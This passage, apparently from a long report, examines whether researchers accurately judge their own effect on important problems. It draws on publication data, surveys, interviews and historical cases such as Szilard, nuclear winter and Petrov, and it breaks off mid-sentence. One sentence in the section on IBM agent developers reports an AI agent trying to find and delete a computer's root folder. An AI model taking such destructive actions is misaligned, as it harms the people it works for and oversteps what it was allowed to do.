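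The model can be used to estimate how much a track record reveals. On a logarithmic scale, luck has a variance of 0.93 and Q has a variance of 0.21, so luck accounts for about four fifths of the variation between single papers by different people. Luck matters less as papers accumulate, because good and bad luck average out. If scientists are compared by their average over five papers each, Q accounts for about half of the variation, and over twenty papers, about 80%.

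One celebrated paper is very little evidence of a biologist's ability, and the record of a risk researcher who has written five long reports is about half luck. A researcher is likely to feel most effective just after a success, although in these data the next paper was no better than usual. Later work gives that confidence a little support. *Hot streaks in artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports that scientists' best papers tend to come close together, and that most scientists have a period of a few years when their work does unusually well.

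Q could also partly reflect a scientist's institution or the size of her research community, not just her talent, and the main sample leaves out everyone who gave up physics early. Sinatra and colleagues did not test whether a high Q in one subject carries over to another, which someone would need to know before leaving a field where she does well.

### What it costs to change problems

Kyle Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that it takes a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to change direction even slightly. The US National Institutes of Health usually funds projects that scientists propose, but it sometimes sets money aside and calls for applications on a topic it has chosen. Myers compared the text of these calls with scientists' earlier work and looked at who applied. Scientists were less likely to apply when a call was further from what they already did, and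 more likely when it offered more money, so Myers could estimate how much money makes up for a given distance. The calls may still be a good use of money, because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

Some of this reluctance is well founded. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far researchers had moved from their earlier work in millions of papers, by comparing the journals each paper cites with those its authors had cited before. Of the papers whose authors had moved least, 7.4% were high-impact, meaning among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those whose authors had moved furthest. Hill and colleagues find that this penalty has grown over the past five decades and that it appears in nearly every field, at every career stage, and in patents as well as papers.

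Scientists might change topics because their work is already going badly, in which case the change wouldn't explain a later fall in impact. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at scientists who had to change topics because of events outside their control. When a journal retracts a paper, other scientists who had built on it may have to find a new direction. These scientists moved further from their earlier work than similar colleagues did, and the impact of their work fell. The COVID-19 pandemic drew scientists towards a new and urgent problem. Papers about the virus attracted a lot of attention, but those further from their authors' earlier work did worse than those closer to it.

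The outsiders who moved in after a star's death seem to be an exception to the pivot penalty, since the growth was strongest among very highly cited papers. But they chose when to enter, presumably with an idea they expected to work there, and all of them stayed within biomedicine. The pivot penalty is an average that includes people with no such idea. American mathematicians also moved when they had a reason to. In *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), Borjas and Doran found that they tended to leave areas that had probably received many Soviet émigrés. It seems that researchers can move but rarely do so just because another problem is more important.

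### When staying is a sound choice every year

The biologist is probably right to feel more effective at wastewater testing than at weapons inspection. Suppose she could write the same number of papers on either topic, and that her move to inspection would be as large as the largest Hill and colleagues measured. Each paper would then have a 7.4% chance of high impact if it were about wastewater and a 2.2% chance if it were about inspection. A high-impact paper on inspection would have to be worth 3.4 times as much as one on wastewater to make up for the lower chance.

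A penalty of a factor of 3.4 is large for a career but small compared with the differences between problems. It is worth only about one point in the 80,000 Hours framework. The biologist gave inspection four more points than wastewater for scale, but two fewer for personal fit when she felt hopeful and four fewer when she felt hopeless. Those gaps in fit correspond to factors of 10 and 100. Her fit scores may include costs that citations don't measure, since large moves also make a paper less likely to be published at all. But even if moving halved the number of papers she could publish, the total penalty would be a factor of 6.7, or less than two points. She may be right that she would do worse at inspection but still be exaggerating how much worse.

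Citations are a poor measure of reduced risk. An inspection method that two governments adopt might get ten citations, while a wastewater paper that changes nothing gets hundreds. The records also come mostly from established fields, where a newcomer competes with people who have spent their careers there. Few people may have spent their careers checking for secret biological weapons, so the biologist might be less disadvantaged in that field, or she might do worse because nobody can teach her. Most of the papers were also written before researchers could leave unfamiliar analyses to AI systems, and those systems may have made it easier to change fields.

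How far ahead she plans may matter more than any of this. Suppose she writes one paper a year, and a high-impact paper on inspection is worth three times as much as one on wastewater. Suppose the full penalty lasts five years and then disappears because inspection has become familiar to her. Neither assumption comes from Hill and colleagues. The table gives the value she can expect, measured in high-impact wastewater papers.

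| | Stays with wastewater | Moves to inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Over three years | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Over ten years | 0.74 | 1.44 |

Over ten years, moving is worth almost twice as much as staying. But the biologist has funding for only three years, and over that period staying is slightly better. She can choose wastewater for that reason without misjudging her abilities or the importance of either problem. When the grant ends, she will have three more years of experience with wastewater, good reason to feel even more effective at it, and probably another three-year grant to apply for.

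## Surveys and interviews of researchers

The biologist's publications would show that she stayed with wastewater testing, but not why. She might doubt that she could design an inspection scheme, or that governments would use one, or she might just need the next grant. Surveys are a way to ask her. Their results show fairly clearly that researchers do more of what they feel able to do, but it is much less clear that the feeling comes first. Few surveys have asked people who work on long-term risk about this.

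### Confidence and careers

Most of the evidence comes from tests of social cognitive career theory, which the psychologists Robert Lent, Steven Brown and Gail Hackett proposed in 1994. According to the theory, people become interested in activities they think they can do well and expect to have good results, and these interests shape their goals. *Predictors of science, technology, engineering, and mathematics choice options* (2018) pools 143 studies from 1983 to 2013. The theory fitted the data well for women and men and for racial and ethnic minorities and majorities. It also accounted for much of the difference in people's interests and career goals.

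Livinti, Gunnesch-Luca and Iliescu (2021), in *Research Self-Efficacy*, used 85 studies with 17,754 participants to examine confidence in doing research. More confident people were more interested in research, more likely to plan a career in it and more productive. All three associations were large, which in psychology often means a correlation of about 0.5 or more. At 0.5, confidence would account for a quarter of the variation in productivity.

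Confidence was only moderately associated with outcome expectations, which gives some support to treating the two as separate beliefs. But outcome expectations here usually concern what the work will do for the researcher, such as helping her career, so they aren't the same as response efficacy. Most of these studies are also about whether people go into research, not which problem they work on. A student who is sure she can run an experiment has a reason to become a scientist, but no particular reason to study pandemics instead of asteroids.

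### Willing scientists and active ones

A survey by Fabian Dablander and colleagues comes closer, because it asked scientists what they do about a danger that most of them take seriously. The team emailed more than 250,000 academics in all disciplines, and 9,220 in 115 countries replied. According to the University of Amsterdam (2024), 83% of respondents were worried about climate change "quite a bit" or "a great deal". *How scientists can contribute to the social movements essential to protecting climate* compares how many said they were willing to take three kinds of action with how many already had.

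| | Willing | Already engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Climate advocacy | 58% | 29% |
| Legal protest | 47% | 23% |
| Civil disobedience | 45% | 10% |

Dablander and colleagues explain the gap with a two-step model. Scientists first have to become willing to act, and the barriers to this are mostly intellectual, such as doubting that the action works or fearing for their credibility. Willing scientists then have to act, and here the barriers are mostly practical, such as lacking time or feeling unskilled. If the model is right, response efficacy matters mainly for willingness and self-efficacy mainly for action.

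Other surveys give a better idea of how much doubt about effectiveness matters. *Prescription for healing the climate crisis* reports that 29% of 2,764 health professionals who were alarmed about climate change were at least moderately less willing to speak publicly about it because they thought doing so wouldn't make a difference. Lack of knowledge held back 37% and lack of time 55%. Among 1,655 less alarmed colleagues, 34% thought speaking out wouldn't make a difference, so the two groups differed little in their doubt about effectiveness. *Actions speak louder than words* cites a survey of almost 2,000 British academics, many of whom supported activism in principle but didn't know what would be best to do.

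Finnerty, Piazza and Levine (2024), in *Scientists’ identities shape engagement with environmental activism*, surveyed 329 scientists from 41 countries. Those who were less certain that activism works did less of it, but whether they thought of themselves as activists mattered most. Seeing science and activism as compatible had a correlation of 0.42 with taking part, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation. A scientist can therefore believe that activism works and still not take part because she thinks scientists shouldn't be activists.

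Fewer than 4% of the academics whom Dablander's team emailed replied, and those already active may have been more likely to reply. That would inflate the percentages and could strengthen or weaken the associations. Public action also doesn't necessarily change research, since a chemist who blocks a road in protest may keep working on the same chemistry.

It is also unclear whether the scientists' beliefs about effectiveness are accurate. Most respondents to Dablander's survey thought that climate activist groups can bring about positive change. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* describes an experiment in which people read short accounts of protests against oil and gas drilling. Some accounts mentioned a scientist who endorsed the protests or took part in them. There was little evidence that mentioning a scientist increased support for climate policies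 or activist movements, or donations to environmental causes. The experiment tested only how written accounts affect the public, so scientists' protests might still work in other ways, such as by putting pressure on officials.

### Which comes first

The career-theory studies mostly use path analysis, which estimates the strength of each link in a chain of causes that the researchers assume in advance. A good fit shows that the data are compatible with that chain, but they may also fit the reverse chain.

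At least one experiment suggests that interest in a job can make people more confident that they can do it. Bonitz (2009), in *Experimental manipulation of vocational interests*, gave 206 college students sets of job descriptions in information technology, sales and teaching. Some descriptions included features that students generally want from a job, and others included less appealing ones. As intended, the students were more interested in the appealing jobs, and this interest made them more confident that they could do those jobs. Part of the effect came from wanting to choose the job. A researcher's confidence in their ability to work on a topic may therefore come partly from finding it fascinating.

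*The Impact of Research Self-Efficacy on Academic Success*, a review of 42 studies, lists earlier successes as one of four main sources of confidence in doing research. Northern Arizona University's *Scientists eager to engage on environment but still hesitate, research shows* reports that environmental scientists who felt they were good at outreach did more of it, while bad experiences put others off. Someone whose first attempt went well by luck could end up more confident and more active than someone equally able whose first attempt went badly.

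Confidence and the choice to go into research may also have a common cause. In the review by Livinti and colleagues, people with a good research environment and a good relationship with their adviser were much more confident, and both could lead a student into research anyway. Lubinski (2013) makes a similar point about the theory as a whole in *Comment on Armstrong and Vogel (2009)*. He wants psychologists to judge claims about self-efficacy against decades of longitudinal research on what determines people's careers. If a student's abilities and interests already predict what she will do, her confidence may add little to the prediction.

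To find out whether confidence affects what scientists choose to study, someone would have to raise some scientists' confidence at random and see what they studied next. The Mastermind experiments can't answer this because the players couldn't choose a different game. Without such an experiment on researchers, we can't tell whether the biologist chose wastewater testing because she was confident in it or became confident mostly because she chose it years ago. In the second case, her confidence would have had little to do with where she started but could still keep her there.

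### Shares that add up to more than the whole

Whatever its source, the feeling would be a good guide if researchers judged their contributions accurately. Joint papers offer a simple check, because co-authors' shares of the work can't add up to more than 100%, even though their counterfactual impacts can rightly add up to more than the whole paper, as Alice's and Bob's did. Herz, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Authors overestimate their contribution to scientific work, demonstrating a strong bias*, found that co-authors' estimates of their own shares add up to more than 100%.

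Juliana Schroeder, Eugene Caruso and Nicholas Epley asked 699 MBA students what percentage of their study group's work they had personally done. The claims in a group usually added up to more than 100%, and the excess grew with group size, with totals of over 140% in groups of eight or more, Medical Xpress (2016) reports. Academic authors showed the same pattern, claiming more relative to an equal share when their papers had more authors.

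People can overestimate their own contributions without being dishonest. In *The individual and the team in collaborative science*, a reply to Herz and colleagues, Herschlag (2020) points out that he is fully aware of the time he spends cleaning up after a labmate, but much less aware of the time a labmate spends cleaning up after him. Kinnl, Moeller and Walter (2023) separated honest mistakes from exaggeration by having pairs of people work on an online task and then paying some of them to report their contributions truthfully. Men and women overestimated their contributions equally, but men exaggerated more when they could earn more by doing so.

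A simple model extends Herschlag's explanation to a whole field. Suppose each member of a group of eight notices all of her own work but only two thirds of everyone else's. She will then claim about 17.6% of the work instead of 12.5%, and the eight claims will add up to 141%, close to what the MBA students reported. If the same were true in a field of 1,000 researchers, each would overestimate her share by only about half, a small error compared with the others in an impact estimate.

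The MBA students sat in the same room, but nobody in a field of 1,000 notices two thirds of what the others do. If a researcher who does an average share notices a twentieth of what the others do, she will think she does about 2% of the field's work, 20 times her real share. If the field has cut the risk of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, she will credit herself with a cut of 200 in a million instead of 10.

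Schroeder and her colleagues found that people claimed less credit when they first thought about what each of the others had done. Nobody can do this for 1,000 people as easily as for eight, or at all, but a researcher who reads widely in her field before estimating her own effect is doing something similar.

Researchers may also overrate their fields. *Researchers overestimate their own honesty, finds study* (Rosund, 2024) describes a Linköping University survey of more than 10,000 researchers. On average, they thought they followed good research practice better than their colleagues did, and that their field followed it better than other fields did. The survey was about ethics, not impact, but if the same bias affects how useful people think their field is, it would make every field's members a little too reluctant to leave.

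### Forecasts that someone can check

Conferences decide on papers within months, so authors' forecasts are easy to check. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues surveyed people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (*How do Authors' Perceptions about their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions and Peer-review Decisions?*, 2022). The median author gave a paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted only about a quarter of submissions. Authors who were also invited to review papers made better forecasts than the others.

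Authors who had submitted more than one paper ranked their own papers by scientific contribution. These rankings conflicted with the conference's decisions about a third of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same papers disagreed with each other about as often, so the conflicts don't necessarily mean the reviewers were wrong. Rejection didn't reliably make people think less of their work, since at least 30% of those with rejected papers said their opinion of the paper had improved after the review.

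Authors know something about which of their papers is better, since guessing would produce disagreement half the time, but they are much too optimistic about each paper's chances. A researcher choosing between two uncertain projects may therefore do fairly well by trusting her sense of which is better. She will do worse when comparing an uncertain project with a sure one. Suppose the sure project is worth 1 unit and the uncertain one is worth 3 if it succeeds. If she believes the uncertain project has a 70% chance of success, she will value it at 2.1 units, but if the real chance is 25%, it is worth only 0.75.

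Such optimism could partly make up for difference-making risk aversion, since it makes long shots look safer than they are. But it depends on people feeling able to do the work. These authors had all finished a paper and were guessing what a few reviewers would think of it, whereas the biologist doesn't yet have any work on weapons inspection to be optimistic about.

### What alignment researchers find promising

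In 2024, AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents generally didn't think alignment research was on track to solve the problem, or that existing projects covered the range of plausible approaches well. Yet they were most enthusiastic about two established approaches: evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, and interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside it. They were least enthusiastic about theoretical work, such as designing provably safe systems.

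Berg and colleagues suspect that people favour evaluations and interpretability because progress there feels direct, tangible, measurable and prestigious in the short term, which would be a clear case of the streetlight effect. But the survey didn't test this explanation. Respondents rated how promising each approach was, but they weren't asked how tangible their progress felt or whether that had influenced their ratings.

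The two findings are also consistent with each other. Suppose a researcher thinks that the field has a 10% chance of solving alignment in time, and that another year of work on evaluations would add 2 percentage points, while a year of theory would add 1. She would say both that the field isn't on track and that evaluations are the most promising approach. Her numbers might be right, or they might be wrong because evaluations make her feel effective.

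Berg and colleagues acknowledge that AE Studio also had a stake in the answer. The company likes to pursue neglected approaches, most of which would probably count as the theoretical work that respondents rated lowest.

Almost all the respondents came from a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk. One critic expected them to be mostly junior people who weren't fully employed in alignment, but about 80% had funding for their work and 18% said they led an alignment organisation or helped to lead one. The sample was probably better than the critic feared, though it may still not represent alignment researchers who never visit the forum.

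Respondents predicted very accurately which approaches their colleagues would find promising. They were worse at predicting other views. For example, most didn't expect artificial general intelligence within five years but thought their colleagues did. People who know which work their colleagues admire can choose it for that reason, so the accurate predictions fit the suggestion about prestige. The predictions fit other explanations equally well, since anyone can see which approaches attract papers and jobs.

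The respondents also scored higher on neuroticism than the general population. Berg and colleagues speculate that sensitivity to negative emotion and aversion to risk may draw people to AI safety and then keep them from bold projects. If so, alignment research would attract people who prefer to be sure that they personally contribute, though the survey didn't ask about that preference.

### Asking about importance and tractability separately

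*Expert Survey* (2025), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues, asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI reliability and security research from a list of 105, scoring importance and tractability separately. This design is better for studying felt efficacy than asking only how promising an area is, because it shows which areas people consider important but hard to make progress in. If someone rates evaluations as promising, a single score can't show whether they think evaluations matter or are feasible.

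A survey can't show whether specialists' ratings of their own areas are right. A specialist who has spent five years on interpretability knows more than an outsider about how tractable it is, but she also has more reason to believe that those years were worthwhile. If specialists rated their own areas as more tractable than outsiders did, either their knowledge or this motive could be the cause. Recording the ratings and checking ten years later which areas had made progress would help, though progress would partly depend on how the ratings had influenced where people and money went.

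CaML, an alignment research group, polled readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and a panel of 15 researchers. Some questions asked where the next dollar would do the most good, with a note that this is different from asking which area is more important overall. The distinction is useful, but short polls on such questions are hard to answer well. One reader objected that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how he defined the terms.

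General surveys of AI experts measure beliefs about the danger but usually not beliefs about what anyone can do about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or experience in machine learning. The table gives average agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
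|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Academics mostly agreed that AI researchers should be concerned, but didn't work on safety themselves. So a researcher may accept that a risk deserves attention but still choose another subject. The comparison with safety researchers is weak, because they made up only about 9% of respondents and mostly came from one fellowship programme. It also can't show whether concern leads people into safety research or safety research makes them concerned. Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas, which is consistent with either explanation.

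### "Other people are on top of this"

Interviews can show why some researchers accept that a problem matters but don't work on it. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. Gates presented the main arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and asked what they thought. Of the 55 who also said whether they wanted to work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. This share probably overstates the interest among all 97, because Gates was less likely to ask the question of people who had rejected the arguments.

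Almost all of those 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. They were looking for what Hamming called an attack, meaning a workable way to approach a problem. It may therefore be easier to bring such people into a field by giving them a well-defined problem that suits their skills than by giving them more arguments that the danger is real. This could draw them to less important work, since well-defined problems aren't always the important ones.

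Interviewees who weren't interested in alignment often felt that it wasn't their problem, since they had other priorities and skills. Some thought they weren't close enough to the forefront of AI research to be useful. Others wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems first. Many interviewees also assumed that governments, leading AI companies or society in general were dealing with the risks or would do so. An outsider may therefore believe that others are doing work that hardly anyone is doing, and conclude that she isn't needed. This is the opposite of the mistake co-authors make when they overlook each other's work and claim too much credit for a joint paper.

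Five or six months later, 51% of the interviewees said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. There was no comparison group, so some of this change might have happened anyway. But the gap resembles the one between willing and active climate scientists, and changing what people believe about a risk seems much easier than changing what they work on.

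### Someone else's responsibility

Some of the examples that Gates's interviewees wanted now come up in ordinary product development. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, systems that use tools and act with little supervision. One said their company's security team had caught an agent trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which holds everything else on the machine.

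Before the interview, each developer rated how relevant various risks were to the product. The researchers then picked five of the relevant risks at random, and the developer ranked them and explained the order. Developers put risks to the product above wider harms such as job losses. For example, 14 of the 35 talked about how well the agent did its tasks, and 13 talked about whether customers would use it.

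Developers tended to rank a risk higher if nobody knew how to fix it and lower if the fix was straightforward, which the streetlight effect wouldn't predict. One developer put leaks of proprietary data near the top because "the way to mitigate that is not fully understood yet."

This may be because they were ranking dangers, not choosing what to do next. Little danger remains once a team has made an easy fix, so it makes sense to worry more about risks that are harder to fix. But when developers talked about reducing risks, 22 mentioned engineering costs, 10 competing business priorities and nine time pressure. The biologist also ranked weapons inspection as more important than wastewater testing, then chose wastewater testing.

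Fifteen developers described risks they didn't fully own, because another team had built the component or because they saw the risk as outside their job. One said he could only make the agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible, and that the rest was the organisation's responsibility. He regarded regulation as "not really my concern."

Leaving a problem to someone else can be sensible, since a software developer may well be worse at regulation than a lawyer, but it works only if the other person does the job. Another developer's agent relied on a tool with a security flaw. The team that owned the tool didn't consider the flaw a priority, so his own team had to work around it. He found out that the flaw wasn't being fixed because it affected his product. A developer who leaves job losses to someone else may never find out whether anyone worked on them.

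All 35 developers worked for one company and had already dealt with risks from agents, so other developers may pay less attention to those risks. Most were trying to prevent product failures rather than catastrophes. Lee and colleagues found that even these developers lacked reliable ways to assess whether their safeguards worked, although they could run their agents repeatedly and watch them fail.

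## Historical cases of individual effect on catastrophic risk

To judge how much one person, such as Leo Szilard in 1939, affected a catastrophic risk, historians have to ask what that person believed they could change, what they did about it, and whether anyone else was about to do the same. Historians can't rerun events without the person, the way a developer can rerun an AI agent to test a safeguard.

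### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who left Germany when Hitler took power, realised in 1933 that if a neutron could make an atom give off two more neutrons, the reaction might spread and release enormous energy. He thought someone might use this to build a bomb, and he took it upon himself to prevent a disaster. He applied for a patent on the idea in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Katja Grace studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and concluded that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention (*New report*, 2015).

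Szilard didn't yet know which atoms would behave this way. In December 1938, chemists in Germany discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. Szilard quickly saw what this could mean, but Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer also independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week. The idea therefore no longer depended on Szilard. Few other physicists wanted to keep it secret, though, so secrecy may have depended on him.

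In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that he and Fermi, who was working at Columbia University in New York, both wanted to be conservative about the possibility of a chain reaction. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would happen.

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what Szilard did next. In February 1939 he wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and said he would cable if they agreed to stop. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. At the end of March, Szilard and his friends cabled a full proposal. Physicists would send their papers to journals to establish who was first, the journals would hold them back, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark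 would share the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and several American groups supported the plan.

In early 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused Leo Szilard's request to withhold results on nuclear fission from publication. That April, his team published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

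The French refused partly because they had read a mistaken news report suggesting that the Americans were already leaking results. They also doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. Weart thinks they might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi or Niels Bohr had written to them. Szilard felt more responsible than Fermi or Bohr did, but they were probably better placed to succeed.

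Szilard had more success in keeping fission research out of print in 1940. He withheld his own paper on reactor design and helped to stop publication of Fermi's measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs. He also persuaded Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, to delay a paper that predicted the element later called plutonium. In June, Gregory Breit, who had learned of the problem from Szilard and Eugene Wigner, began asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before publishing them. Within weeks, Breit's committee controlled what American physicists published on fission.

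American physicists would probably have stopped publishing fission research eventually even without Szilard's campaign for secrecy. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped soon after war broke out in September 1939, even though his proposed pact to withhold results had failed. If Americans would otherwise have waited until their country entered the war in December 1941, his campaign brought secrecy forward by about a year and a half. This could have mattered, because American scientists isolated plutonium during that time.

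It is less clear that secrecy slowed Germany down. Graphite, a form of carbon, can slow neutrons in a reactor, but it is useful only if it absorbs few of them. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded from his measurements that graphite wouldn't work, and Germany relied on scarce heavy water instead. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. But *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) argues that Bothe was right about the graphite he had. Both sides used the same wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Even with that value corrected, his graphite absorbed nearly twice as many neutrons as the best American graphite, because it contained more boron.

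Bothe could have learned from Fermi's figure that impurities were the problem, but not where to find purer material. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke, which makes the purest graphite, had stopped in January 1940. The first American reactor used about 330 tonnes of graphite, according to *The atomic bomb* (2026). Ord adds that Soviet scientists published accurate measurements of graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. He also reports that the Germans understood by July 1940 that plutonium could be used in a bomb, so delaying Turner's paper didn't keep the idea from them.

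Secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who guessed that the United States was working on a bomb when leading physicists' names disappeared from the journals. According to MIRI, Grace concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have made much difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilard tried both to keep fission secret from Germany and to interest the American government in it. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, which received $6,000 for uranium and graphite. Popular histories often treat this as the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

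Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt led to a government committee on uranium, but in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian says he thinks another part of the government would have set up a similar committee without it. One of Roosevelt's advisers already knew about fission, and the Naval Research Laboratory was looking into it. The committee mostly funded small experiments, and by 1941 the Americans thought a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort. They changed their minds because of a British report that a bomb might not be very hard for the United States to build. The committee's chairman didn't pass the report on, so a British emissary came over and convinced several influential American scientists in person. One of them, Vannevar Bush, then took control of the research and accelerated it.

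The spending supports Wellerstein's view. By Ord's figures, the programme spent $15 million in its first three years of official support and about $1.8 billion in the next three, so the spending that immediately resulted from the letter was less than 1% of the six-year total. Ord still credits Szilard with the largest role in getting the government involved. He also lists Bush among the people who held the programme back, whereas Wellerstein calls Bush probably the most important person in getting it started. Bush may have done both at different times, but the disagreement shows how hard it is to summarise one person's effect, even when historians have most of the documents.

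Szilard's failure to persuade Joliot-Curie to withhold his results may have mattered more to the American bomb than the letter to Roosevelt did. George Thomson, one of the scientists who alerted the British government after the French paper appeared, later chaired the committee that wrote the British report. If Joliot-Curie had not published, the British might have started later, and the Americans might have waited longer for the report that persuaded them.

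Historians also have to decide whether getting the American bomb sooner was good. *Are you really in a race?* argues that the scientists feared a race that wasn't happening, since Germany decided against a large bomb programme in 1942. On this view, their advocacy may have brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, the two powers might have found it easier to agree on controls. But the estimate of a decade is for the combined effect of all the scientists who urged the project on. If Wellerstein is right about the letter, Szilard himself deserves little credit or blame.

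Ord thinks trying to build a bomb before Germany was reasonable given what the scientists knew. He concludes that they showed foresight and had some notable successes, but that their efforts didn't obviously do good overall. Szilard was right early on about the power of the bomb, and later about the danger of an arms race, but he was worse at judging which of his own actions would matter. In Grace's interview, Wellerstein says he thinks Szilard's most important contribution was the campaign for secrecy, because it led physicists to create a system for reviewing papers that later became part of the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Szilard had meant the campaign to contain a danger, not to help a government build a bomb.

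### Two leaders and a scientific paper

For almost four decades after Hiroshima, people who studied nuclear war mostly looked at blast, heat and radioactive fallout. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that burning cities and forests would also produce enough smoke to block sunlight. Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan modelled the effects, which they called nuclear winter, in *Science* in December 1983. They calculated that a war with several thousand megatons of explosives could darken the sky and cool land to between −15°C and −25°C, and that even 100 megatons on cities could cause months of freezing weather.

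Sagan believed the finding about nuclear winter could change policy if enough people heard about it. He described it in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, almost two months before the paper appeared. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that could trigger a nuclear winter.

In a 1985 interview with the *New York Times*, Ronald Reagan compared nuclear winter to the nineteenth-century volcanic eruption that caused snow in July, and said that a nuclear war might have no winner. In a 2000 interview, Mikhail Gorbachev recalled that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act.

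These remarks are good evidence that the research reached Reagan and Gorbachev, but weaker evidence that it changed what they did. Reagan had already said in his March 1983 speech on missile defence that he hoped to make nuclear weapons obsolete. That October, he wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him greatly depressed. Gorbachev had economic reasons to cut military spending, and he was speaking fifteen years later, when he could choose which motives to emphasise.

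Historians have generally doubted that the nuclear winter finding affected American policy. In *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), Lawrence Badash describes how the Defense Department used the finding to defend its existing arms build-up, arguing that the build-up would prevent nuclear war and therefore nuclear winter. Gorbachev's testimony makes an effect on Soviet policy more plausible, but a leader can sincerely remember an argument as decisive when it only strengthened a decision he would have made anyway.

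By 1983, no single researcher was essential to the discovery of nuclear winter. Crutzen and Birks had already published the main idea, and Soviet scientists were running their own climate model. Sagan was probably harder to replace as a publicist, since few scientists were as famous. But his fame also linked the research to his political views, which gave opponents a reason to distrust it. The whole idea became easier to dismiss when other scientists found milder cooling in 1986, although later models again found that a large nuclear war could cause severe cooling and famine.

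### One officer in a chain

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet bunker near Moscow when a satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. He doubted that the United States would begin a war with so few and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

According to 80,000 Hours, Soviet protocol required Petrov to report an attack and his superiors to retaliate if he did. A nuclear war might have killed around 50 million people at first and billions more through famine, so 80,000 Hours credits him with preventing roughly a billion deaths. This estimate assumes that only his decision kept a faulty satellite from causing a war.

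Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 missile warning to be a false alarm, couldn't launch anything himself, and his report would have gone up a chain of command to the country's leaders. Ground-based radars could also have detected real missiles several minutes later, and they found nothing that night. When an organisation honoured Petrov at the United Nations in 2006, Russia's mission there insisted that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would even have considered using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system.

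The mission had a reason to make the Soviet system look safe, and people don't always follow procedures in a crisis. Relations were unusually bad that month because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had heard that an attack was under way and had only minutes to decide. Petrov later said nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported an attack. He also thought it was lucky that he was on shift, because his colleagues, unlike him, had only military training.

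Petrov's counterfactual impact depends on two unknown probabilities. Suppose there was a 50% chance that another officer would have reported a real attack, and a 1% chance that the leaders would then have launched before the radars could contradict him. Petrov would have cut the chance of war by half a percentage point. If a war would have killed a billion people, he saved five million lives in expectation. If the chance of a launch was only one in ten thousand, the expected number falls to 50,000. Both figures are very large for one night's work, though they are only a 200th and a 20,000th of the number of lives 80,000 Hours credits him with saving.

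### From a reaction to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were popular in refrigerators and spray cans because they hardly react with anything. In 1973 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what happened to them after people released them. In *Nature* in 1974, they proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that protects life from most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation:

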